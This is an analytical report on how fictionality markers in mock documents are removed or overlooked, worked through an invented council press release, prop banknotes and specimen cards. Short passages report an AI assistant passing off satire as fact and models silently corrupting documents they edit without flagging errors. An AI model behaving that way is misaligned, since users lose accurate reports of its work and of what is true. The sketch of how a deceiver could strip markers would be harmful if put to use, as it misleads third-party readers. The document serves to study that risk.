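# How easily fictionality markers can be removed from AI-made mock documents

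## Fictionality markers, appended labels and the ways they are lost

A mock document is a text or image that imitates a real kind of document, such as a press release, a letter or a receipt, for a purpose that everyone in the exchange knows is fictional. People use mock documents in training exercises, novels, lessons and films, and AI systems can now produce them in seconds. A mock document can mislead someone who was not part of the original exchange and has only the document to go by.

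The same thing happens without AI. Residents of Kings County, Nova Scotia, received a mock letter, produced by the army, about the release of eight grey wolves in the north of the province. The Government of Canada's *Activities* page on domestic operations says the letter was for training purposes only and went out to the public by mistake. It was dated 19 September, appeared to be on provincial letterhead and was signed by a "large mammal biologist", according to CFJC Today's *Army apologizes after Nova Scotia residents receive fake letter warning of wolves*. Nothing in the press description would have given a resident reason to doubt the letter.

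The number of mock documents people request from AI systems is unclear. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) gives a rough count for fiction in general, reporting that 35% of 573,000 English-language chatbot conversations contained the word "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene". This count includes requests for computer code that mention a "script", and it misses the many fictional requests that use none of the four words. Mock documents make up an unknown share of fictional requests.

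Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies honesty norms to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which "both speakers know" are not direct expressions of first-person views. It defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to. A model that writes a mock letter on request therefore does not lie to the user. But a stranger who later receives the letter is not one of the two speakers and has not consented to anything. Anthropic treats help with material that might deceive other people as a matter of avoiding harm, separate from the model's own honesty.

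In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) argued that a fiction writer pretends to make assertions without intending to deceive, as someone playing charades might pretend to be Nixon. Because pretending depends on intention, a text is fiction because of the writer's stance, supported by conventions that suspend the usual commitment to truth, and not because of any feature of its wording or meaning. Searle added that fiction would look like lying to someone who did not understand these conventions. If he is right, nothing in a realistic mock document shows that it is fictional unless somebody adds a marker.

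### Markers inside the document and labels beside it

A fictionality marker is a feature inside a document that shows it is fictional, such as an invented name, an impossible date, or a layout or numbering scheme that no genuine document of that type uses. An appended label is a statement above, below or beside the content, such as the closing line "This is a fictional example."

How easily a fictionality marker can be removed depends largely on how much of the document relies on it. Anyone can replace a surface marker without changing anything else. A substantive marker is a fictional element that other content relies on, so removing it means rewriting that content too. Names, dates and formats can each be either kind.

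| | Surface marker | Substantive marker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | A "Ministry of Tidal Affairs" that appears only in a letterhead | A job reference in which every project belongs to an invented employer |
| Impossible date | A receipt with the date 31 February | Minutes of a meeting about who will work on 30 February |
| Altered format | An invoice number with letters where real ones have digits | A tax form that asks for quantities no tax office collects and adds them into a total |

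Dates and formats tend to be surface markers, and the examples of them in the right-hand column are somewhat contrived. Names can be either kind. A company name that occurs forty times is still a surface marker if only the name is invented.

*IdeaLens* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that substance outlasts wording. It concerns a different property, whether an AI system thought up a story, and compares an idea-based detector with prose-based ones. People wrote 50 stories in their own words from the outlines of AI-written ones. The idea-based detector flagged 96% of the originals and 68% of the human versions, while the prose-based detectors flagged nearly every original and almost none of the human versions. Replacing the names of characters and places with random ones lowered the idea-based detector's mean score only from 79.8 to 69.4. But the writers had no reason to hide anything,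 and they kept 94.1% of the outline on average. Someone who wants to remove a substantive marker would target it first, so the 68% probably overstates how well such a marker would last.

### Origin marks

An origin mark is a visible notice, a piece of metadata or a hidden signal showing that an AI system made the content. It doesn't show whether the content is true, since a company can have a model draft an accurate press release and an army can write a false letter about wolves without using a model.

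European law is mostly about the origin of content. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to put machine-readable markings on their output, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Those who use such systems to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose that they did. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a technical signal that makes artificial origin detectable, from labelling, which is a visible notice that AI made the content. The stated aim is to help people recognise when AI has generated or altered what they see (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

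The rules address fiction at one point. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that they set lighter labelling requirements for deepfakes in evidently satirical or fictional works, but that the Commission reads those categories strictly. A short mock letter may have no origin mark, because free-form text cannot carry metadata and, according to Freshfields' summary of the final EU code, text of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) needs no watermark.

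Readers confuse where a document came from with whether it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge news posts with images. As legislators hope, AI labels made participants less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-made images. But the labels also made participants more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. An origin mark on a mock document might therefore do some accidental good by making readers suspicious. But it would also make them suspicious of true documents, and readers who come to rely on the mark may trust an unmarked fake more than they otherwise would.

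### How markers disappear

Find-and-replace swaps one string for another throughout a document. It changes surface details such as names and dates but leaves substantive markers mostly intact, and sometimes the replaced text no longer fits with them.

Reformatting moves the content into a new layout or file type, as when someone pastes a letter into an email or takes a screenshot of part of a page. The sentences survive, but headers, footers and unusual layouts often do not, so appended labels and altered formats are the most likely to be lost. This kind of loss is well documented for origin marks. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot of an image is enough to lose its provenance metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues, in a preprint not yet peer reviewed, uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61%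 of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped those signals afterwards, whether or not the uploader wanted them removed.

In a second model pass, a language model edits, summarises or rewrites the finished document. Of the three operations, only this one can remove substantive markers with little effort, because the model can rewrite the content that depends on them at the same time. The model can also drop a fictional frame without being asked to. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of four AI assistants by 22 public broadcasters, Radio France asked why people hate Tesla. Perplexity based part of an otherwise factual answer on a satirical column, including a detail about the hostile reactions that people face if they drive a Tesla to a left-wing family dinner. The EBU and BBC noted that nothing in the answer indicated that this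 was satire.

Very different people can carry out these operations. A careless forwarder makes no deliberate changes but sends on whatever part of the document is at hand. Someone who wants a usable template or a tidier page spends a minute editing and deletes the odd line at the bottom without much thought. A determined deceiver goes through the whole text, perhaps with a model's help, and then checks the result.

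### Effort, traces and notice

Judging a marker requires knowing how much effort it takes to remove, what traces the removal leaves (such as a leftover name or a total that no longer adds up), and whether recipients notice the marker when it is still there. The last criterion matters because even a marker that nobody could remove is useless if readers overlook it.

The closest measurement of the effort needed to remove fictionality markers comes from satirical headlines. West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire*, built an online game in which players edited headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, so that other players would take them for real news. Players scored higher for changing fewer words. Changing "God" to "Bob Dylan" in "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" was enough to make it a headline a serious newspaper could run. Of 2,801 edited headlines, 33% differed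 from the original by one word and 57% by at most two.

Among the edited headlines with at least two ratings, 36% were judged serious by consensus, compared with 8% of unedited satirical headlines and only 57% of genuine news headlines. West and Horvitz attribute the failure of the largest edits to headlines so absurd that no rewording could remove the humour. Those headlines are about the closest thing in the data to a substantive marker.

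In the game, about 35% of the unedited *Onion* headlines were not judged satirical, even though the players knew they were meant to spot satire. Part of that figure is an artefact, because many headlines had only two raters, who could split evenly. A resident opening an official-looking letter has not been told to look for signs that it is fictional.

Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, later gave the editing task to language models, and their experiment is the closest thing to a measured second model pass. Student raters took 49% of GPT-4's edited headlines for real news, compared with 33% of the human players' edits, 4% of the *Onion* originals and 81% of genuine headlines. GPT-4 changed an average of 3.8 words per headline and the players 2.9. The game had rewarded players for making small edits, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the model's advantage.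 Newer models would presumably do better than GPT-4, but a press release is far longer than a headline, with more places to put a marker and more chances for an editor to miss one. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### The fresh-document baseline

Anyone who finds removal tedious can skip it, and write or generate a new document with no markers in it. For a determined deceiver, then, the resistance of any marking scheme is at most

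min(cost of removing the markers, cost of making an unmarked document from scratch).

Weaving the fiction more deeply into a document makes it harder to remove, but doesn't make it harder to produce a new document without markers, which has been getting easier. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that generative AI greatly reduces the skill, time and effort needed to make a realistic image, compared with tools like Photoshop. Faking text never took much effort. West and Horvitz remark that taking the humour out of a satirical headline needs much less creativity than writing one, but a forger needs only dull official prose, not satire. If a model declines to supply the unmarked version, the document becomes harder to get from that model, but the forger can still use other models or an ordinary word processor. The new document also carries no traces of removal, because it never had a marker.

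When someone carelessly forwards a mock document, a marker works only if it stays attached and the next reader sees it. None of the preceding points apply, because that person never weighs the effort of different options.

No published experiment seems to have put AI-made mock documents with known markers through the three operations and counted what survives, so the available evidence comes from related cases. Specimen cards and prop banknotes show what recipients overlook. Satire that circulates without its label shows how labels are lost, and fictional papers that chatbots repeated show what models do with markers in plain view. Pseudonymisation tools, which substitute the names and identifiers in real records, indicate how thorough replacement can be. AI-made receipts and text watermarks mostly involve marks of origin, so they help show how markers are lost but not what a reader would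 conclude. Comparisons of invented facts with inserted strings come closest to testing whether it matters if a marker is part of a document's content or only on its surface. None of these cases combines all the kinds of marker in one mock document, so a constructed press release is needed to illustrate where each operation takes effect, though it provides no measurements.

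## One mock press release under three kinds of editing

The press release below is an invented example for a media-literacy class. No UK council is called Ostrell Vale Borough Council, and the bridge, the councillor and the law are also invented. The analysis is based on reasoning about this one document, not on measurement, and a different release might fare better or worse.

> **Ostrell Vale Borough Council**
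>
> Press release, ref. HERON/−12½
>
> **Tinder Bridge to close for forty days**
>
> Ostrell Vale Borough Council will close Tinder Bridge to all traffic on 31 June 2026. The Keeper of Spans ordered the closure under the Resting Bridges Act 1911, which requires each road bridge to close for forty days every ten years.
>
> "Engineers found no fault with the bridge, but the Act still requires the rest," said Councillor Maud Fennimore, Ostrell Vale's transport spokesperson.
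>
> Residents may ask the Keeper to shorten the rest. Requests must reach OVBC within 14 days of the closure, by 14 July 2026. The Keeper can grant them only if the bridge has carried fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day since its last rest.
>
> Buses from Ostrell Vale to Lower Pell will use Mill Road until the bridge reopens.
>
> Press contact: press@ostrellvale.example
>
> This is a fictional press release for a media-literacy class.

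The council's name occurs six times in four forms: twice in full, twice as "Ostrell Vale", once as the initials OVBC and once in the email address. No real website can have an address ending in ".example", so messages to it go nowhere. The closure date is impossible because June has only thirty days, and the deadline of 14 July depends on that date. The reference number is negative and ends in a half, which presumably no council's filing system allows. The last line is an added label.

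The Keeper of Spans and the Resting Bridges Act are the substantive markers, and the bridge closes only because of them. Five of the eight sentences in the body mention or presuppose one of them. Engineers find no fault with the bridge in a sixth, which rules out the ordinary explanation that it needs repairs.

The table assumes a particular version of each operation. For find-and-replace, someone who wants the release to look real makes one replacement per marker. For reformatting, someone copies the body text into an email without the header and footer. For the second model pass, someone asks a capable model to turn the release into a realistic announcement from a real council, and the model does so. "Gone with a trace" means the marker has disappeared from its most obvious place, but something else in the text still reveals the change.

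| | Find-and-replace | Reformatting | Second model pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's name | Gone with a trace: four of six mentions remain | Left | Gone |
| 31 June | Gone, often with a trace in the deadline | Left, unless software corrects it | Gone |
| Reference number | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Keeper and Act | Gone with a trace: the bridge still has to rest | Left | Gone, together with most of the story |
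| Label in the last line | Gone | Gone | Gone |

### Find-and-replace

Replacing the council's full name with a real one changes two mentions and misses four. The letterhead has the new name, but the buses still leave from Ostrell Vale, residents send their requests to OVBC, and journalists write to an address at ostrellvale.example. Replacing the short name, "Ostrell Vale", changes four mentions, because the full name contains it. This misses the initials and the email address, where the two words run together. It also leaves "Borough Council" in place, which is wrong if the real body is a city or county council.

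These leftovers last until somebody proofreads the page, which takes a minute or two for 150 words. They would last longer in a forty-page report, and even software built to replace names misses some of them. The smaller invented names, such as Tinder Bridge, Councillor Fennimore and the bus destination Lower Pell, also don't match a real council. Each is quick to replace, but the editor needs to know the area, or look it up, to choose a name that local people would believe.

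An editor can delete the reference number and the label without leaving a trace, because nothing else in the release depends on them. The Keeper and the Act are harder to remove. If the editor replaces them with a real official and a real law, only the names change. In the edited release, a real law requires every road bridge to stand empty for forty days every tenth year, and the councillor still says that the engineers found nothing wrong. Even a reader who knows nothing about highway law would probably find this odd.

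The closure date, 31 June, falls somewhere in between, because the 14 July deadline depends on it. If an editor moves the closure to 12 May and forgets the deadline, residents have nine weeks instead of the stated fourteen days. A change to either of the real dates next to 31 June is harder to catch. If the new date is 30 June, the deadline is exactly fourteen days later and the change leaves no trace. If it is 1 July, the deadline is one day too early.

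This holds for any number of days, because the thirty-first of June would fall between 30 June and 1 July. Counting *n* days forward from it gives *n* July, the same as counting from 30 June, so a deadline after the closure can't reveal a change to 30 June. Counting *n* days back gives (31 − *n*) June, the same as counting from 1 July, so a date before the closure can't reveal a change to 1 July. If the release also said that the Keeper gave ten days' notice on 21 June, no real closure date would fit both the notice and the deadline.

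Even so, the dates may conflict by only one day, and people count days differently. If 1 July counts as the first of the fourteen days, the period ends on 14 July and the dates agree. Derived dates probably help a suspicious reader confirm that someone has altered a document more than they help an unsuspecting reader notice it.

### Reformatting

Copying the body into an email removes the letterhead, the reference number, the press contact and the label. The council's name still appears four times, and the mentions of the Keeper and the Act are unchanged. The label is the easiest part to lose because it comes at the end, and a person who wants only the news has no reason to copy it.

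Police in Wyoming, Michigan, worry about the same kind of loss. After an AI-generated image of a collapsing local bridge circulated there, police spokesman Andrew Koeller described how a post may be labeled a joke until someone takes a screenshot, crops it and shares it again (FOX 17's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns*). He was describing a general pattern, not what happened to that image. In his account, the label can be lost without anyone intending to deceive.

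An impossible date can also disappear without anyone intending it. "31 June" stays unchanged in an email because an email is only text, but if someone enters it in a calendar, web form or publishing system, the program has to turn it into an actual day.

Some programs carry a date's extra days into the next month. In JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, a number too large for its place "carries over", according to MDN's reference page *Date() constructor*. A program that passes in the numbers for 30 February 2026 gets 2 March, and one that passes in 31 June gets 1 July. PHP, a language that runs many websites, does much the same. Mocek (2018), in *Possible to create Datetime from wrong month day*, complained to PHP's developers that the language turned 31 September into 1 October. He pointed out that PHP rejected 32 February, although 31 February is no more real, and that nobody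 asked to send a message on 31 February would think of sending it on 3 March. The developers replied that PHP had always worked this way, as documented. In 2022 the maintainer of the date functions closed the complaint and said he would oppose a change.

Other programs move the date back. In Java, another widely used language, the "smart" setting converts a day beyond the end of the month to the month's last valid day, so 31 June becomes 30 June (OpenJDK, *Enum Class ResolverStyle*). The "strict" setting rejects the date. One user's bug report to OpenJDK involves the same date as the mock release, and there the program stopped with the error "Invalid date 'JUNE 31'". In that case the marker remains visible in the error message, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

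In the mock release, a program that carries the surplus forward produces 1 July and leaves the one-day discrepancy, but one that moves the date back produces 30 June, which fits the deadline and leaves no sign of the marker.

The same text can give different results in different browsers. In *Day of month overflow should be parsed as an ISO style date*, Diehl compared how the Firefox, Chrome and Safari engines read "2009-02-31". Firefox and Chrome produced 3 March, while Safari treated the date as invalid. With a time of day added, Firefox also treated it as invalid, until Diehl changed its code to match Chrome. The change, though unrelated to fictional documents, removed one more place where an impossible date would have raised an error.

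People correct such dates too. *Leap Years, Lost Days, and Coding Calendars* (2024) describes a blog post dated 29 February 2011, a day that never existed. The date stayed in the file for over a decade, until the blog's software failed on it and the blogger had to choose a real one. By then he could not tell whether he had written the post on 28 February or 1 March. A basic weakness of impossible dates as markers is that they look like typing errors. A helpful colleague or program will fix them, and a person who does so may never wonder whether the document is genuine.

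### A second model pass

A capable model can remove all the surface markers in one pass because it works on the whole page at once. It can recognize that OVBC and the email address also name the council, choose a real date and recalculate the deadline, write an ordinary reference number, and leave out the last line. People already ask models to make similar changes when adapting a letter for a new recipient. Horvitz and colleagues found that GPT-4 could already turn satirical headlines into passable news.

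Models also make mistakes when they edit, and those mistakes might leave traces. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. They asked each model for an edit and then for its reverse, so a perfect model would return the original document. In one accounting task, the model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them again. The researchers scored the result on its content, so a changed quantity in a recipe counted heavily, but a reordered list of ingredients didn't count.

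After one such pair of edits, the three best models scored between 94% and 97%. After ten pairs, they scored between 71% and 81%. The errors were sparse but severe, and the models didn't point them out. The documents ran to several thousand tokens and came with thousands more tokens of irrelevant material, and scores were lower for larger documents. A 150-word press release is much easier to edit, and a single pass would probably leave few or no accidental traces.

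The same experiment suggests that models make a different kind of edit from a careful find-and-replace. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which would have let them change a few words and leave the rest alone. The models mostly rewrote whole files instead, and they scored about six points lower on average than without the tools. When a model regenerates the full text, any marker in it can change, including ones the user never mentioned.

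Which markers survive therefore depends on what the user asks for. A model that proofreads the mock release would probably correct 31 June as a slip and leave the Keeper in. A summary would probably drop the reference number and the label but keep the Act, because it is the reason for the closure. In both cases the substantive markers outlast the surface ones, although nobody is trying to remove any markers.

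If the user wants a realistic announcement, the model has to remove the Keeper and the Act and find a new reason for closing the bridge. Repairs are the obvious choice. But then the councillor can't say that the engineers found no fault, and residents can't ask anyone to shorten the bridge's rest. The vehicle limit loses its purpose, and the forty days become arbitrary. Only the opening sentence and the bus diversion can stay roughly as they were. The model can easily make these changes, but the user gains little by starting from the mock release, since asking for a new one would have taken about as much effort.

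Cutting the fiction out takes less work than rewriting it. The Act appears throughout the release, but the main news survives without the six sentences that involve the Act or rule out repairs. The release still announces that the council will close a bridge on a certain date and that buses will take another road. It gives no reason for the closure, but a short traffic notice doesn't need one.

A marker would be harder to cut if the news itself were fictional. Suppose the release announced that the council had appointed a new Keeper of Spans. Without that office, there would be nothing to announce. When judging whether a marker is substantive, it helps to ask what would be left if someone deleted every sentence that mentions it. The number of such sentences is a poor guide on its own.

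### What editing can't supply

Once the release names a real council, readers can check its claims against the council's records or telephone the council. *Services starting with O*, an index page on the website of Rossendale Borough Council in Lancashire, links to live roadworks updates and the latest news. The council's published minutes of 30 September 2015 list the mayor, councillors and officials who attended. Editing a press release doesn't change such records, so a resident who doubted a closure notice could still look for the roadworks on such a site and for the councillor in such a list.

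Fact-checkers already work this way. In June 2026 a picture circulated on Facebook that supposedly showed migrants climbing out of a lorry on the M62 motorway. Evidence about whether this had happened came from National Highways, which runs the motorway and had "no log of this incident", according to Full Fact's *No evidence viral picture of ‘migrant lorry’ stopping on M62 is real* (2026). The image also had a hidden watermark from OpenAI's tools. This was evidence about the image's origin, but Full Fact couldn't tell from it whether someone had made the whole picture with AI or only edited a real photograph.

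A missing record isn't conclusive, since a lorry might stop briefly without anyone logging it. It would be stronger evidence for a planned bridge closure, because the council is supposed to have announced the closure itself and its staff can say whether it did.

A release from an invented council is harder to check in one respect, because there is no press office to deny the story. A search for Ostrell Vale finds no council, but a reader might put that down to a misspelling or a very small place. Replacing the invented name with a real one gives a sceptical reader somebody to ask, but it also makes the release far more believable to everyone who doesn't ask, which I expect is most readers.

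Checking can also cause disruption, even when it works. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, an AI-generated image appeared to show that part of a railway bridge in Lancaster had collapsed. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge at about half past midnight and fully reopened the line at around 2am, after inspections found no damage. LBC reported that the image delayed 32 passenger and freight services, some as far away as Scotland.

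*Railways* (Hendy, 2025), a transport minister's answer to a parliamentary question, explains that Network Rail treats such an image like any other unconfirmed report from the public. The company slows or stops trains, sends staff to look, and checks the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. Because the bridge was real, staff had plenty to check the image against, but trains had to wait while they did so. A false notice about a road bridge would presumably cause less disruption, though the council would still have to answer the calls.

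### The price in realism

The Resting Bridges Act makes the mock release harder to turn into a convincing fake, but also less realistic as a press release. A teacher might want pupils to practise looking up the sender and checking the contact details, but they don't need to do either if the second sentence shows them that the release is invented. Similarly, council staff rehearsing their response to a sudden closure may stop taking the exercise seriously when they read about a Keeper of Spans. The Canadian army presumably made its wolf letter look like an ordinary official notice for the same reason.

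Some users, such as bus dispatchers practising diversions, would hardly mind the Act. They need a bridge, a date and a route, and the legal basis of the closure makes no difference to them. But those details remain when someone cuts the Act out, and a deceiver who wants people to avoid the bridge needs the same ones. To protect that part of the release, its author would have to make the bridge or the route conspicuously fictional, and the dispatchers would then lose the realism they need.

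The surface markers inconvenience the user much less. An odd reference number or a label on the last line does no harm to a lesson. An impossible date is more of a nuisance, since nobody can put the exercise in a calendar. These markers cause little trouble largely because so little depends on them, which also makes them easy to remove.

An invented place may offer the best trade-off between usefulness in teaching and difficulty of removal. Pupils can learn to question a press release from Ostrell Vale about as well as one from a real town, and the release can mention as many invented streets, villages and councillors as its author likes. Someone converting it by hand would have to replace each one with a real counterpart and make sure that the bridge, the bus route and the councillor all belonged to the same area. A model with access to maps and council websites could do much of that work,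 so an invented place mainly hinders people who edit by hand.

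## Specimen cards and prop banknotes: markers left in place and overlooked

A mock document can pass as real without any editing if its recipient overlooks the markers. People have overlooked clearly printed markers on sample Social Security cards and film money for decades.

### The card in the wallet

In 1938 the E. H. Ferree company of Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in each wallet it made, to show that a real card would fit. The US government had created Social Security numbers two years earlier to keep track of workers' earnings, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009). A company executive thought it would be clever to use the actual number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher, so the sample cards showed 078-05-1120. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth* describes what happened to her number.

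The card was half the size of a real one and printed all in red, with the word "specimen" across its face. Woolworth and other department stores sold the wallets all over the country, and many buyers adopted the number on the card as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it. The agency voided the number, told the public not to use it and gave Whitcher a new one. In all, more than 40,000 people reported the number as theirs, and 12 were still using it in 1977.

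These people did look at the card, since they had to read the number off it. Whitcher said they thought the number was their own, and that she couldn't understand "how people can be so stupid". A kinder explanation is that people recognize an altered format only if they know the usual one. In 1938 a buyer who had never held a real card had no reason to find a small red one odd. Readers can understand the word "specimen" without having seen a real card, but the word doesn't explain what to do with the number.

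The markers were also in the wrong place, because people used only the number, which was the only genuine part of the card. An employer presumably received nine digits on a form, without the red ink, the small format or the word "specimen".

### Film money

US rules on colour pictures of banknotes rely partly on the picture's size and one-sidedness. The Secret Service regulation *Color Illustrations of United States Currency* (1996) allows such pictures on three conditions, which the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Image Use* page still lists. The picture must be less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real note's length and width. It must be one-sided. After the final use, the maker must destroy or delete the plates, files and anything else that contains the image.

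A permitted picture must have less than 56% or more than 225% of the area of a real note, so it looks wrong next to real money in a till. If the Woolworth card had half the area of a real card and the same proportions, it had about 71% of the length and width, which would have met this standard. A blank back gives the picture away when someone turns it over, whatever its size. The recipient can notice either feature without reading anything. Destroying the plates and files doesn't affect pictures already in circulation, but it stops anyone from using the same images later to print full-size, two-sided copies.

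None of these conditions requires a printed warning. The prop notes that turn up in shops tend to have the warning but lack the other features. They look like ordinary money at a glance, are printed on both sides and rely on their wording to identify them as props. In Dubuque County, Iowa, the notes had "For Motion Picture Purposes" across the top and "In Props We Trust" on the back, according to Radio Iowa's *Fake 20s appear in northeast Iowa during social media marketplace sales* (2026). A woman who tried to spend one at a baseball game said she had been paid with it in a Facebook Marketplace sale. The county had three recent cases. In November 2026, a volunteer fire department found that it had received a note with almost the same wording at an event (WPXI's *Local fire department says it was given prop money during event*).

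Official figures on marked notes are patchy. Police in Juneau, Alaska, received nine reports in a month of people using or trying to use them (Coin World's *Movie prop money found circulating in Alaska*, 2017). Germany has better totals, but they don't separate marked notes from other counterfeits. The Bundesbank, the German central bank, counted 67,963 counterfeit euro notes in payments in 2025. It said a large proportion were easy to recognise and some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them (Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*). In the first half of 2026 the total was about 30,000, and the share of simple counterfeits rose slightly. More of them now had other wording, such as "facsimile" or "Geçersiz", Turkish for "invalid" (Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*). A German shopkeeper who doesn't know Turkish could read "Geçersiz" without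 realising it is a warning.

These figures can't show how often the wording works, because they probably leave out the people who noticed it in time. A cashier who reads "Prop copy" and hands the note back may never report it.

Some users of prop notes do remove the marker. The Bundesbank's *More counterfeit money in circulation* reports that on some notes found in the first half of 2025, somebody had covered "MovieMoney" and put an imitation signature in its place. This is easy to do because the wording is a surface marker.

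But sellers have a reason to leave the wording in place, because a marker that buyers can see and shopkeepers overlook is useful to them. RAND's *Movie Money in the EU* (2024), a commentary based on a study for the European Commission, describes the disclaimers as mainly a pretence to cover criminal intentions. The notes are illegal despite the wording, because they don't follow the European Central Bank's rules for film money. Yet sellers offer them openly on large shopping sites, and it has been hard to convince judges that such obvious fakes count as counterfeiting. In March 2026 police in Halle seized altered notes with a face value of more than €1 million, which a man had sold online as "play money" (Landeskriminalamt Sachsen-Anhalt, 2026).

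A deceiver can therefore also leave the markers in and hope nobody notices them, instead of removing them or making a new document. This takes no effort, and the risk may be small. For example, when a pizza shop manager in Independence, Missouri, told a customer that he would have to confiscate a prop $100 note and call the police, the man said "Oh, really?" and walked out.

### What people check

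Coin World's *Movie prop money being passed in circulation* (2016) describes a manager who thought the paper of a prop note felt wrong, so he tested it with a detector pen. He looked closely enough to find "FOR CINEMATIC USE ONLY" and "FOR MOTION PICTURE USE ONLY", in bold capitals on both sides, only after the test.

Van Marwijk, Tollenaar and Verhulst (2025), in *Kennis en waardering van eurobankbiljetten in Nederland*, report a telephone survey of 1,013 Dutch adults for the country's central bank. In their private lives, 56% had never checked whether a euro note was genuine, and 75% had not done so in the past year. Those who hadn't checked in the past year mostly said that they trusted the notes (52%) or the person who gave them the money (28%). Respondents could name 2.6 security features on average. The most common answer was the watermark (73%), and only 3% mentioned the note's dimensions.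 The other 97% might still notice a half-size note, because people can notice a wrong size without thinking of size as a security feature.

Embarrassment may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. The Dubuque County sheriff thought people hurry through private sales because they find them awkward. Almost nobody in the Dutch survey gave embarrassment as a reason for not checking, but people may not like to admit it to an interviewer.

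Checking isn't very reliable either. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) tested how well central bank experts and members of the public could spot actual counterfeits by sight. It scored them with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart, where 0 is chance, and counted 1.25 as decent performance. A score of 1.25 is equivalent to about 73% correct answers for someone who sees equal numbers of real and fake notes and doesn't lean towards either answer. The experts did reasonably well even with half a second per note. The public did better than chance but fell short of 1.25.

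*Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (2021), by the same three researchers, tested whether a conspicuous design element could direct people's attention. They made fakes by replacing one security feature in images of genuine notes, either the hologram or the green number, with the same feature from a counterfeit. On some images they drew a pink frame around one of the two features. In the main experiment, 422 people saw each note for one second. They spotted more fakes when the frame was around the false feature than when it was around a genuine one. They also did better when told to expect more fakes, although the true share was always half. Overall detection was still rather poor. A second group, made up of students, had unlimited time and did better, but showed the same pattern.

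Outside an experiment, people have good reason to expect no fakes. The Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports about 14 counterfeits per million genuine euro notes in 2025. Van der Horst and colleagues note that people who search for rare things miss a disproportionate share of them. Mock documents are presumably rare among the letters and notices that most people receive, so a stranger would start with much the same trust.

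The comparison is limited because the experiments used imitation security features, which are harder to spot than a line of capitals, and because a shop assistant handles a banknote for a second or two without reading it. People read letters, so they are more likely to notice a sentence in the body of a mock letter than one on a banknote, though satire shows that readers can miss absurd names too. Receipts, tickets and identity cards are probably closer to banknotes, since people look for the total, the date or the photograph and ignore the rest.

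A prop banknote can also be identified without its marker. Even if someone covers the words "Prop copy", the paper still feels wrong and the security features are still missing, so a bank will catch it. An ordinary letter has no watermark or hologram to check, so a recipient who misses the fictionality marker in a mock letter may find no other sign on the page that it isn't real.

### Values that belong to nobody

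Institutions that need realistic examples reserve certain values for fiction or testing so that they depend less on people's attention. A machine can then reject a value that a person has accepted. The ".example" address in the Ostrell Vale release uses one of these values. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, reserved that ending in 1999. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reserves blocks of telephone numbers for drama, and North America has the numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the standard for passports, illustrates that standard with specimens from a fictional state, Utopia, whose code, UTO, belongs to no real country.

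| Reserved value | What happens when someone uses it | What a realistic replacement has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Email address ending in ".example" | The message goes nowhere | An address at a domain that somebody has registered |
| Telephone number for drama | The call doesn't connect | A number that is in service, or looks as if it could be |
| Passport code for Utopia | A system that compares the code with a list of countries finds no match | The code of a real country, which can check its own passport records |

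A reserved value improves on the Woolworth card because the marker is in the number itself, so someone who copies the number onto a form also copies the marker.

The protection still depends on somebody running the check. People went on using Whitcher's number for many years after the Social Security Administration voided it. Many web forms check only whether an email address has the right format, so they accept one ending in ".example". A paper document may not be checked at all. For example, a resident could read the Ostrell Vale release and take another road to work without ever contacting the press office.

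People also can't tell from a rejection alone that a value is fictional. In 1940 the Social Security Board, the predecessor of the Social Security Administration (SSA), published a pamphlet whose cover showed a card with the made-up number 219-09-9999. According to the SSA, a woman complained at the Social Security office in Provo, Utah, in 1962 that her new employer wouldn't accept that number. When staff explained that it couldn't be hers, she showed them her copy of the pamphlet as proof. The rejection had kept her from using the number, but she took it for her employer's mistake. People can just as easily blame a bounced email on a typing error.

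Reserved values probably help most when the reader must use the value to be harmed. If a careless colleague forwards a mock invoice to the accounts department, an account number that no bank can issue should make the payment fail, even if nobody notices anything odd. A dead telephone number at the bottom of a mock closure notice does little to prevent harm, because the harm comes from readers believing the date and the road given in the notice.

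### Replacing a reserved value

A reserved value is also a surface marker, but a deceiver who wants the document to pass a check has to replace it with a live value, which has an owner and records. Sceptical readers then have somebody to ask, as they do when a document names a real council. A real identity number may belong to someone like Whitcher, who had to take a new number and was visited by the FBI about the old one. The Social Security Administration could also find the people who shared her number, down to the last 12, whereas an employer with a single form presumably could not tell that thousands of others had written the same digits.

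An invented value that only looks real has no owner who could cause trouble. Like the reserved value it replaces, it fails if anyone tests it, but it doesn't appear on any published list of fictional values. It works as well as a real value on a recipient who never checks.

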